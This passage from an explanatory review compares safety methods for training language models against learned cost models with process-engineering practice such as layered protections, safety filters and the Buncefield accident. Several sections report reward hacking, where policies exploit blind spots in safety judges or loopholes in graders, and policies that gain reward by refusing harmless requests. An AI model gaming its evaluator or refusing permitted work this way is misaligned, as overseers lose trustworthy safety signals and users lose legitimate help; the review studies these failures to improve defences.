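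The cost models classified answers as safe or unsafe with 95.6% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the next two. From the second round, the researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, which may explain part of the drop.

### A dispute about ranking and labels

Pandit and colleagues argue that the rankings distort this cost model. Even if two answers are both harmless, the ranking term raises the cost of the slightly worse one. Because k answers produce k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, they conclude that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In their example with five answers, one that annotators labeled safe receives a positive cost.

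However, the formula in Dai and colleagues' paper includes two label terms for every comparison, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. If the model can assign any cost to each answer and the rankings agree with the labels, this formula never gives a safe answer a positive cost. The problem can arise if each label counts only once and another term keeps the scores small, or if annotators rank a safe answer as more harmful than an unsafe one.

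Pandit and colleagues replace the ranking model with a classifier trained on 2,500 labeled answers. Dai and colleagues had also tried using a classifier's output as the cost, but it reduced harm much less than their combined model. The two results need not conflict, since the classifiers were trained on different data.

### Newer constrained methods

Later methods change how the constraint enters training, but most still rely on learned costs. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* aims to reduce the memory and computing needed to train separate reward, cost and language models. SafeDPO turns the problem into supervised learning, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. That paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost during generation. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to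 models that handle images, and again adjusts the multiplier using a moving average of the cost model's scores. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) maximizes one objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds.

Pandit and colleagues apply a fixed penalty weight to any amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. They state that if rewards lie between −R and R, a weight of R/ε keeps the excess at or below ε. The rewards of two policies can differ by as much as 2R, so a general guarantee needs a weight of 2R/ε. Both weights limit the excess in predicted cost.

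HC-RLHF trains a model against a pessimistic cost limit, then tests it on prompts kept out of training. It returns no model if the upper confidence bound on the average cost exceeds the limit.

Suppose the test uses 4,000 prompts, the average cost is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 4. At 90% confidence, the upper bound is about −0.42, so the model passes a limit of zero. If the cost model underestimates this policy's cost by 0.6 on average, the true average is about 0.1 and the policy violates the limit. More prompts would narrow the confidence interval but not reduce the 0.6 error. The HC-RLHF proof defines safety by the learned cost, so its guarantee does not cover this error.

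The paper reports no failures in 30 trials with a small language model, but it used the same cost model to check for failures. In a separate check on 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answer more harmless in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with 25 ties. This suggests a real improvement, though it does not test the 90% guarantee.

*IR³* (2026) uses a multiplier to limit reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high learned reward without doing what people want. The method estimates how much of the reward comes from hacking and raises the multiplier when the estimate exceeds a ceiling. Its guarantee also depends on a learned estimate, so a new form of hacking that the estimate misses would not raise the multiplier.

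### What happens when policies train against a judge

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., 2026) studied policies trained with Jev, a commercial safety judge that returns the probability that an answer is harmful. When Jev is less than 93% confident either way, a system can pass the answer to a stronger judge. A harmful answer that Jev rates as safe with at least 93% confidence gets no second check.

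Before training, the researchers compared Jev's judgments with human labels. Jev confidently classified 30 of 267 harmful answers (11.2%) as harmless, but never confidently classified a harmless answer as harmful. All its confident errors were therefore the kind a policy could exploit.

They then trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, mostly using Jev's probability that an answer was harmless as the reward for harmful prompts. Another judge, Qwen3Guard, scored the answers but did not affect training. The researchers tracked the amount of harm that Jev confidently passed and its share of all remaining harm. These can move in opposite directions. For example, if harmful answers fall from 200 to 20 per 1,000 and the ones Jev misses fall from 20 to 8, missed harm falls from 2% to 0.8% of answers but rises from 10% to 40% of all harm.

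This was the usual pattern. Training made the models safer, and the amount of harm that Jev missed fell in all 11 runs with this kind of reward, clearly so in seven. But in most of the 11 runs, missed harm made up a larger share of the harm that remained.

A simpler reward had a worse effect than the original. In two runs, the reward was 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below 50% and 0 otherwise, and the amount of missed harm rose in both. A likely reason is that this reward is the same at 49% as at 5%, while the original rises with every reduction in the probability.

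The result matters for constrained training because a penalty that applies only to violations also gives the policy no incentive to reduce cost below the limit. Achiam's argument that reducing cost below a threshold adds little safety assumes that the cost is correct. When the cost is learned, the safety of a policy just inside the limit depends on how accurate the model is there.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found clearer hacking in models trained on tasks with images. In one setting with a 2-billion-parameter model, the learned reward kept rising while a more reliable evaluation got worse, and the hacking rate reached 42.6%. A reward for correct formatting alone rose 4.7-fold, while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. Some policies also earned reward by refusing harmless requests, which would also satisfy many safety limits.

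A flaw in a learned cost model does little damage if the policy never encounters it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a judge that accepted any answer to a math problem if it lacked the usual box around the result. One policy began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. Another policy, which had not been primed to give such answers, produced only 5 in 76,800 samples and never exploited the flaw.

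*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of optimizing a simplified substitute for what people want. Some gap between the substitute and what people want does seem inevitable, but Lee and colleagues' results show that training can still reduce harm overall. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which takes a statistical view, lists the question of when such optimization remains safe as an open problem.

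### Staying close to the data

Constraint learning is the operations research term for fitting a model to data and using it as a constraint in an optimization problem. A common safeguard is to keep the solution within the convex hull of the data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the observed points. If the reactor's data cover loads from 1 to 4, this rule excludes the region above 4.5 that the model wrongly predicts is safe, and the optimizer returns the correct load of 3.

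With several variables, the hull is stricter than separate bounds on each variable. Suppose a plant has run at low load with low pressure and at high load with high pressure. Separate bounds would allow high load with low pressure, which the plant has never tried, but the hull would not. The hull would still include every point between the two groups, even if the plant has never run there. The method therefore assumes that the model interpolates well. It is also hard to apply to text, since there is no obvious sense in which the average of two harmless answers is another harmless answer.

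Trust-region methods check the model during optimization. In process design, an engineer may replace a slow, detailed simulation with a fast fitted model, called a surrogate. The optimizer uses the surrogate to choose a step within a limited region around the current point, and the engineer runs the detailed simulation at the new point. If the actual improvement is close to the predicted one, the region can grow. If not, the optimizer rejects the step, shrinks the region and often refits the surrogate.

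The reactor's fitted model predicts that raising the load from 4 to 4.5 would reduce the violation from 0.33 to 0. A detailed simulation would show the violation rising from 1 to 1.5, so the optimizer would reject the step. Many versions also correct the surrogate's value and slope at the current point, as modifier adaptation does with plant measurements. The method assumes that the detailed simulation is accurate and practical to run occasionally.

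Language-model training has a partial equivalent. Developers usually penalize the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from a reference model's. This keeps the policy closer to answers the cost model was trained on, but it doesn't test whether the cost model scores new answers correctly.

Even a small KL divergence from the reference model can let a policy select harmful answers that the cost model misses. Suppose all the reference model's answers to a certain prompt are harmful and the cost model labels 6.7% of them safe, as in the earlier example. A policy that gives only those mislabeled answers, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.067) = 2.7, whatever their length. With a KL weight of 0.1, the penalty lowers the objective by only 0.27, so any larger gain in reward makes the change worthwhile.

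### Pessimistic costs and ensembles

A developer can add a margin to the predicted cost. In the example with 100 candidates, adding 0.4, or two standard deviations, means that a candidate 0.3 over the limit passes only if the model underestimates its cost by at least 0.7. The chance that any of the 100 passes falls from 99.9% to about 2%. But with 10,000 candidates, about two would pass, so a margin that works for one search may be too small for a stronger one.

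The margin also excludes safe candidates. A candidate whose true cost is 0.3 below the limit passes 93% of the time without the margin and 31% with it. Refusals could be among the few answers that still pass, which would make a language model less useful.

An ensemble is a set of cost models whose average or highest predicted cost is used. If three models have independent errors, the chance that all three pass a given violating candidate is 0.067³, or about 0.03%. Among 100 such candidates, the chance that at least one passes all three is about 3%.

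In practice, the models often make the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, another safety classifier, on the 30 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. Llama Guard 3 also confidently passed 15 of them, and a third classifier, WildGuard, missed 16. Requiring both Jev and Llama Guard 3 to pass an answer would therefore have halved the confident misses. That is a useful improvement, but if the two classifiers' errors had been independent, only about three misses would have remained.

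Disagreement within an ensemble is also an unreliable sign of error. If all its members learned from annotators who overlooked the same kind of harm, they will predict the same wrong cost, and a margin based on their disagreement will be small.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes a more direct form of pessimism. The aim is to find a reward model that minimizes the largest error over the policies that might exploit it, and the paper applies the same approach to learned simulators. This is difficult to do for a cost model because calculating the error requires the true cost, or at least a reliable bound on it.

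Chen and colleagues' ZO-LBPG uses new human judgments, rather than a separate cost model, to estimate how far each policy is from the limit. However, it relies on the assumption that the relation between those judgments and true harm is known.

### New labels as the policy changes

If annotators label the policy's latest answers, they can catch errors in the cost model that the optimizer has found. In the example, they could label all seven candidates that passed as violating the limit. But the retrained model would have different errors, and the next round of optimization would search for those.

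Wolf and colleagues tested this process with rewards rather than costs. They repeated labeling, reward-model training and policy training four times. A reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human annotators, so the researchers could measure the "true" reward. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the learned reward models had 70 or 160 million.

The learned reward models became more accurate with each round, and the policies exploited them less. Training on labels from all rounds worked much better than using less of the earlier data. But the gains shrank after three rounds for most methods, and some exploitation remained after four. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to unlearn the exploits they had already learned. Restarting from the original policy was more reliable but left less room for improvement.

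These results support collecting labels repeatedly, as Dai and colleagues did. The simulated annotator made the test easier by always applying the same standard. Human annotators may disagree or miss the same harm in every round, in which case new labels would not correct the error.

### Evaluators kept out of training

A policy has less opportunity to exploit an evaluator that was not used to train it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes using Qwen3Guard as a reward to train a small language model, then using a larger language model and WildGuard, rather than Qwen3Guard, to score the trained model's safety.

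The choice of evaluator can change how large an improvement appears. Pandit and colleagues tested their model on 120 prompts designed to get around its safety training. Their own cost model rated 106 of its answers safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's. In a separate comparison on 1,172 prompts, people preferred Pandit's model for harmlessness 677 times and Safe RLHF 455 times, with 40 ties. The human result suggests a smaller advantage, though the two tests used different prompts and measures.

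A separate evaluator helps only if it doesn't share the training judge's errors. In Lee and colleagues' tests, language-model judges, including frontier models, caught at most one of 10 answers that people had labeled harmful but Jev had confidently passed. If developers had evaluated the trained policy with another automated judge, they would probably have missed most of these answers.

### Will better cost models solve the problem?

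These errors should matter less as cost models improve. Halving the standard deviation of the errors in the example, from 0.2 to 0.1, reduces the expected number of passing candidates from 6.7 to 0.13 in 100. Even an imperfect cost model can still be very useful. Harmful answers fell from 53% to 2.45% in Safe RLHF, and Lee and colleagues reduced the success rate of attacks on one model from 28.7% to at most 3.3%.

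Training against a cost model does not always make the cost model's errors more common. Pandit and colleagues trained a model against their cost model, and people judged 6.2% of the answers classified as safe to be unsafe. The same error rate was 9.2% for answers from Safe RLHF, which had not been trained against that cost model.

But a stronger search can cancel out an improvement in accuracy. In the example, if the standard deviation of the errors is halved but the optimizer examines 50 times as many candidates, it finds as many errors as before. The experiments above mostly used language models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they may understate what a more capable policy could find.

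A cost model may also become more accurate on average and still have the same blind spots. When Jev's developers released a new version, the number of harmful answers it confidently passed on the same test fell only from 30 to 29. Requiring 99% confidence before accepting Jev's verdict reduced the share of harmful answers it missed from 11.2% to 1.9%, but a stronger judge would have had to check 63% of all answers.

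How much the remaining errors matter depends on the kind of harm. A cost model that misses a few mildly offensive answers may be good enough if the aim is to make them less common. But if a single answer could help someone cause a disaster, a low average error offers little reassurance, because the optimizer may find the rare case where the model is wrong.

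## Testing the limits and adding protection outside the optimizer

Process engineers test a new controller in stages before connecting it to the valves, even if its optimizer has converged and every limit has an accurate sensor. They also install separate equipment that acts if the controller fails, so that an error in the optimizer need not cause an accident.

### Commissioning a controller

Qin and Badgwell describe the usual sequence for MPC. Engineers choose the quantities the controller will measure and adjust, then run a short pre-test to check the instruments and basic controllers. In the main plant test, they step the inputs day and night, aiming for a signal at least six times as large as the noise. Operators may intervene if the plant reaches a critical situation. The engineers then fit a model to the data.

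Next, engineers run the controller against a simulated plant. They check how each output responds to disturbances and new setpoints, and what the controller does when the plant violates a major limit. They also change the simulated plant's gain and dynamics so that it no longer matches the controller's model.

This deliberate error would expose the growing swings that full corrections caused in the previous section's reactor. Full correction diverges if the plant responds more than twice as strongly as the model predicts, while half-strength correction tolerates a response up to four times as strong. In a simulation with a perfect model, full correction looks ideal because it removes the error in one round.

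After the simulations, engineers install the controller on the plant's computer and run it in open loop, where it makes predictions from live measurements but does not move the valves. They compare those predictions with what the plant does. If the results are good, they close the loop and refine the tuning. However, an open-loop test covers only the operating points that the plant already visits, and the new controller may choose others.

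Qin and Badgwell warn that even thorough simulation cannot cover every combination of active limits. When they wrote, engineers also lacked good methods for detecting that a model had deteriorated after commissioning. Most products could detect a sensor that had failed completely but not one that drifted within its normal range.

### What a mean cost hides

Researchers usually judge a constrained policy by comparing its mean cost at the end of training with the cost limit. In the CSPO benchmark, the final score was an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest quarter of the results. This makes comparisons of algorithms less sensitive to chance, but a safety engineer would want to examine the highest costs first.

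*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the rare disasters permitted by a limit on expected cost are unacceptable in safety-critical systems. A short test may miss these disasters. If a policy fails in 1% of episodes, there is an 82% chance that 20 test episodes will include no failure. Recovery metrics such as time to safety add information about violations during training, but they too can only describe violations that occurred.

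Reinforcement learning developers could borrow process engineers' tests. They could start a policy in states that already violate a limit, change the simulator's dynamics, or disable a sensor, then report the worst result along with the mean.

### How many clean trials a rare failure requires

Suppose a policy completes n independent trials without a violation. The 95% upper bound on its violation rate p is the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

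$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the violation rate is about 1% per trial. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean trials, or about 470,000 trials if one has a violation. If each trial is a one-day batch, 300,000 trials take more than 800 years.

The trials must also resemble actual use. Three hundred runs from the same starting point provide little evidence about other starting points. A simulator can easily produce 300,000 trials, but they bound only the violation rate in the simulator.

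Separate protections can greatly reduce the amount of testing. Suppose an accident requires two devices to fail, one with a probability of 1 in 10 and the other with a probability of 1 in 100. About 30 clean tests of the first and 300 of the second support these figures, and if the failures are independent, the pair fails 1 time in 1,000. Testing the pair as a single unit would take about 3,000 clean trials. (Confidence in the combined figure is slightly lower, because either bound could be wrong.)

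### Layers of protection

A plant relies on protections outside its optimizer for safety. An alarm prompts an operator to act. An interlock blocks an action or stops equipment when required conditions are not met. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it shuts down, or "trips", part of the process when a measurement reaches a dangerous value. A typical relief valve opens under the pressure itself and needs no electronics.

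Engineers estimate the combined effect with layer-of-protection analysis. The UK's Process Safety Leadership Group explains the method in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. In its simplest form, the accident frequency is

$$f = \sum_i f_i \prod_j P_{ij}$$

where f_i is the frequency of initiating event i, and P_ij is the probability that protection layer j fails when that event occurs. The full formula also includes factors such as the chance that leaking fuel ignites.

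Suppose a reactor's temperature control fails once every ten years. The operator fails to respond to the alarm 1 time in 10, and the automatic trip fails 1 time in 100. The accident frequency is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 \text{ per year}$$

or one accident in 10,000 years. In the group's risk matrix for a single scenario, this is the highest frequency shown for accidents that kill people, and a site may accept it only after reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

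The international standard IEC 61511, which covers safety instrumented systems in the process industries, limits the failure rates and risk reductions that engineers may claim. The Process Safety Leadership Group explains the limits in the edition that was current when it wrote. Engineers may not claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 11 years, for an ordinary control system unless it meets the standard, even if its record looks better. They may claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for an alarm that operates through the control system.

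The group accepts a protection layer only if it is effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer has to detect the danger, determine what to do and bring the process under control in time. A separate high-level alarm is therefore a complete layer only if someone or something can respond to it and stop the flow. For a layer to be auditable, the site operator must be able to check that it still works, usually by regular tests.

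### One sensor for several layers

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the trip use the same temperature sensor, and half of the trip's failures come from that sensor, which fails 1 time in 200. When the sensor fails, both layers fail. Including the cases in which they fail for separate reasons, the probability that both fail is about 0.0055, instead of the 0.001 obtained by multiplying.

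The basic controller may use this sensor too. If the sensor's failure causes the loss of control every ten years, the alarm and the trip do not protect against it.

| Shared sensor | Accident frequency |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 years |
| Alarm and trip | 1 in about 1,800 years |
| Controller, alarm and trip | 1 in 10 years |

The Process Safety Leadership Group does not let a site count an alarm from a tank's gauge as protection against the failure of that gauge. Two layers of protection may also share a valve or an operator. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), part of the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), notes that operators both control the process and respond when control fails, which makes their independence hard to demonstrate.

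A second sensor of the same type helps less than it seems to if both can fail for the same reason, such as a design fault or a wrong calibration procedure. HSE recommends different kinds of technology, such as relief valves, along with separate utilities and physical separation.

### Buncefield

In December 2005, several protections failed together at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London. The official report, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, found that the gauge on a petrol tank stuck at 3:05 a.m. while the tank was filling. Supervisors commonly used the tank's three high-level alarms to decide when to act, but all three depended on the gauge, so none sounded.

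The tank also had an independent high-level switch, with its own sensor, that should have sounded another alarm and closed the incoming valves, but the switch was inoperable. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The installers thought the padlock was only to prevent tampering and left it off. As a result, the periodic tests meant to confirm that the switch worked could leave it disabled.

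Petrol began to overflow at 5:37 a.m., and more than 250,000 liters had escaped when the vapor exploded shortly after 6:00. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, courts convicted five companies and ordered them to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August, or about 50 times a year. If each failure had put the tank at risk of overfilling, even two independent layers that fail together 1 time in 1,000 would have allowed one accident in 20 years. Staff didn't log all the failures, and the operations manager didn't know how often they happened. The COMAH Competent Authority also found that the site depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often inoperable.

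### Safety filters for learned policies

In reinforcement learning, the closest counterpart to an interlock is a safety filter, which checks each action the policy selects and changes it if it is unsafe. A simple version, called action projection, replaces an unsafe action with the nearest permitted one.

Suppose a reactor is 10 degrees below its ceiling. Each unit of extra heating u₁ raises its temperature by 4 degrees at the next step, and each unit of extra feed u₂ raises it by 3. The policy proposes u = (2, 1), which would raise the temperature by 11 degrees. With a = (4, 3) and a permitted rise of b, the nearest permitted action is

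$$u^* = u - \frac{\max(0,\; a^\top u - b)}{\|a\|^2}\, a$$

For b = 10, this gives (1.84, 0.88), which takes the reactor exactly to its ceiling.

A control barrier function limits how quickly the system can approach the boundary. Unlike the log barrier, it is not a term in the objective. If each step may use only half of the remaining distance, b is 5 and the filter changes the action to (1.04, 0.28). The extra distance helps when the model is wrong. If each unit of heating really adds 5 degrees instead of 4, this action raises the temperature by 6 degrees and stays within the limit, while the first projection raises it by 11.8 degrees and overheats the reactor.

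Systems that respond slowly need a check that looks more than one step ahead. A predictive safety filter simulates the proposed action followed by a backup plan, and accepts the action only if the plan stays within the limits. Suppose the tank that overflows at 10 meters is at 8.5 meters and rising by 0.5 meters per minute. Throttling now would stop the rise at 9.75 meters. If the policy proposes waiting another minute, the level in the simulation reaches 10.25 meters even with the strongest throttling afterward, so the filter throttles immediately, which keeps the tank in its viability kernel.

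Oh and colleagues distinguish these filters from shields, which developers build for a simplified version of the environment with finitely many states. A shield can therefore use exact methods to find the safe actions, but its protection depends on how accurate the simplification is.

The safety layer of Magliano and colleagues changes only actions that approach a limit. Its guarantee requires a perfect model and exact constraints. In many practical cases, it also requires the robot to have at least as many independent controls as active limits.

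### What recent filters achieved

A filter need not reduce the final reward, although developers often worry that it will hold back learning. Oh and colleagues prove this for a perfect filter, which changes an action only when that action could take the system out of its viability kernel. With the filter treated as part of the environment, training is safe from the first step, a standard algorithm's convergence guarantee still applies, and the best filtered policy achieves the same reward as the best safe policy. On tasks from Safety Gymnasium, they observed no violations during training, and the final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered policies.

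The theorem applies only if the developer keeps using the same filter after training. In the reactor with a load ceiling of 3, the filter reduces every higher load to 3, so the profit is 21 whether the policy proposes 3 or 5. Training on that profit doesn't teach the policy to distinguish the two loads, so the policy may overheat the reactor if someone removes the filter.

A policy that relies heavily on an imperfect filter will also get more unsafe actions past it. Suppose the filter misses 1 unsafe action in 100,000. If the policy proposes 100 unsafe actions a day, one gets through about every three years, compared with one every 100,000 years if it proposes one a year. A developer can discourage unsafe proposals by subtracting a small penalty from the reward each time the filter overrides an action. With a perfect filter, this doesn't reduce the best achievable reward, because the policy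 can avoid the penalty by proposing the action the filter would have substituted.

*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a predictive filter that is learned without an explicit model of the system, and gives a sufficient condition for proving that the system remains safe. The filter needed much less computation per step than conventional ones and intervened less often than the filters it was compared with. Extending the proof to uncertain systems and using the filter on real equipment remain future work.

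*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) trains a filter on trajectories along the boundary of the safe region, where its decisions matter most. In an experiment, a human drove a real vehicle around an oval track while the filter corrected the driver's commands. The filter slowed the vehicle before a turn and changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees) near the track's edge. In one segment, the driver failed to make a turn and the filter kept the vehicle on the track. The experiment shows that the method can work on real hardware, but it doesn't establish how often the filter fails.

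*Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) added a filter to a learned steering policy for electric vehicles. The filter simulates possible steering rates over a short period and chooses the permitted one closest to the policy's proposal. In ordinary tests, the filter made almost no difference. The average tracking error was 0.386 meters with it and 0.387 meters without it. Its weakness appeared only in tests that started the vehicle as far as 4.2 meters from its path, where the filter intervened often but did not prevent every departure from the permitted corridor.

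### When the filter and the cost share their data

The engineers' rule about shared components suggests a problem for learned filters. Suppose a developer trains a language model against a learned cost model, then adds a second model to block harmful answers. In tests, the cost model and the filter each miss 10% of harmful answers. If their errors were independent, they would both miss the same harmful answer only 1% of the time. But if they learned from the same labels and half of their misses coincide, the figure is 5%. Lee and colleagues found an overlap of about this size between two safety classifiers.

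Training can make the overlap matter more because it tends to increase the share of the remaining harm that the cost model misses. If the cost model misses every harmful answer that remains, the filter misses half of them, even though it missed only 10% in the original test. If the filter is the cost model with the same threshold, it blocks none of them.

For a learned filter, the shared component could therefore be a dataset, a set of labeling instructions or a pretrained model that both systems started from. Likewise, if a robot's developer fits the filter's model to the same logs as the training simulator, both may be wrong about how the robot behaves in conditions missing from the logs. Running the filter on a separate computer would protect against a computer failure but not against this error.

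A developer can estimate the filter's miss rate, the share of harmful answers it fails to catch, by testing it on harmful answers that the trained policy gives. People or another reliable method must find these answers without using the filter, or the test will leave out the ones it misses. To bound the miss rate at 1%, the developer needs a test in which the filter catches about 300 harmful answers and misses none.

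New annotators with different instructions would make the filter more independent. A protection that works differently may help more, just as a relief valve works without relying on a temperature sensor. For example, a language model without permission to delete files cannot delete them, even if every classifier labels the command harmless. Such restrictions can block specific actions, but they cannot be used to tell whether a paragraph of advice is harmful. A human reviewer can judge the advice, but adds little independence if they mostly follow the classifier's score.

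### Reinforcement learning on real chemical plants

Few plants could allow an untrained policy to learn by trial and error. *Applying Reinforcement Learning for Batch Trajectory Optimization in an Industrial Chemical Process* (2021) calls this infeasible and trains its policies on two models instead. One is based on physical and chemical principles, and the other is a neural network that combines such a model's estimates with historical plant data. The optimized batch trajectories showed 3% higher profit than the current ones.

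Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, and the chemical company JSR tested a reinforcement learning controller in closed-loop control of a distillation column in Japan (Yokogawa, 2022). The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators had been adjusting two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support, the companies chose this task because conventional controllers had not solved it, and they left those controllers in place where they worked well.

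The companies commissioned the controller in much the same way as engineers commission MPC:

1. They trained it on a simulator of the plant.
2. They checked its behavior against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and against live data. Experienced operators judged whether its instructions made sense.
3. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand.
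4. They let it control the valves directly, within rule-based limits.

A manager at ENEOS Materials, which took over the plant from JSR, said at a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active throughout closed-loop operation, and operators could switch the controller off and return to conventional control. The companies had also planned how to respond if the controller malfunctioned.

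The first closed-loop test ran for 35 days in early 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had adopted the controller after a field test of almost a year. Control Global reports that by 2026 the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems, and that in its first year it had cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by about 40% compared with manual control. These are the companies' own figures, but years of routine production are stronger evidence of the controller's usefulness than a simulation.

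Operating without a problem is much weaker evidence about rare accidents than about frequent problems. If problems occur at a constant rate, 35 days without one imply, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most about one every 12 days. Four years without one imply at most about one every 16 months. To establish a rate below one in 10,000 years from operation alone, the column would have to run for about 30,000 years without a problem. Engineers can instead test the alarms and interlocks separately, and check that a fault in the controller or its sensors would not also disable them.
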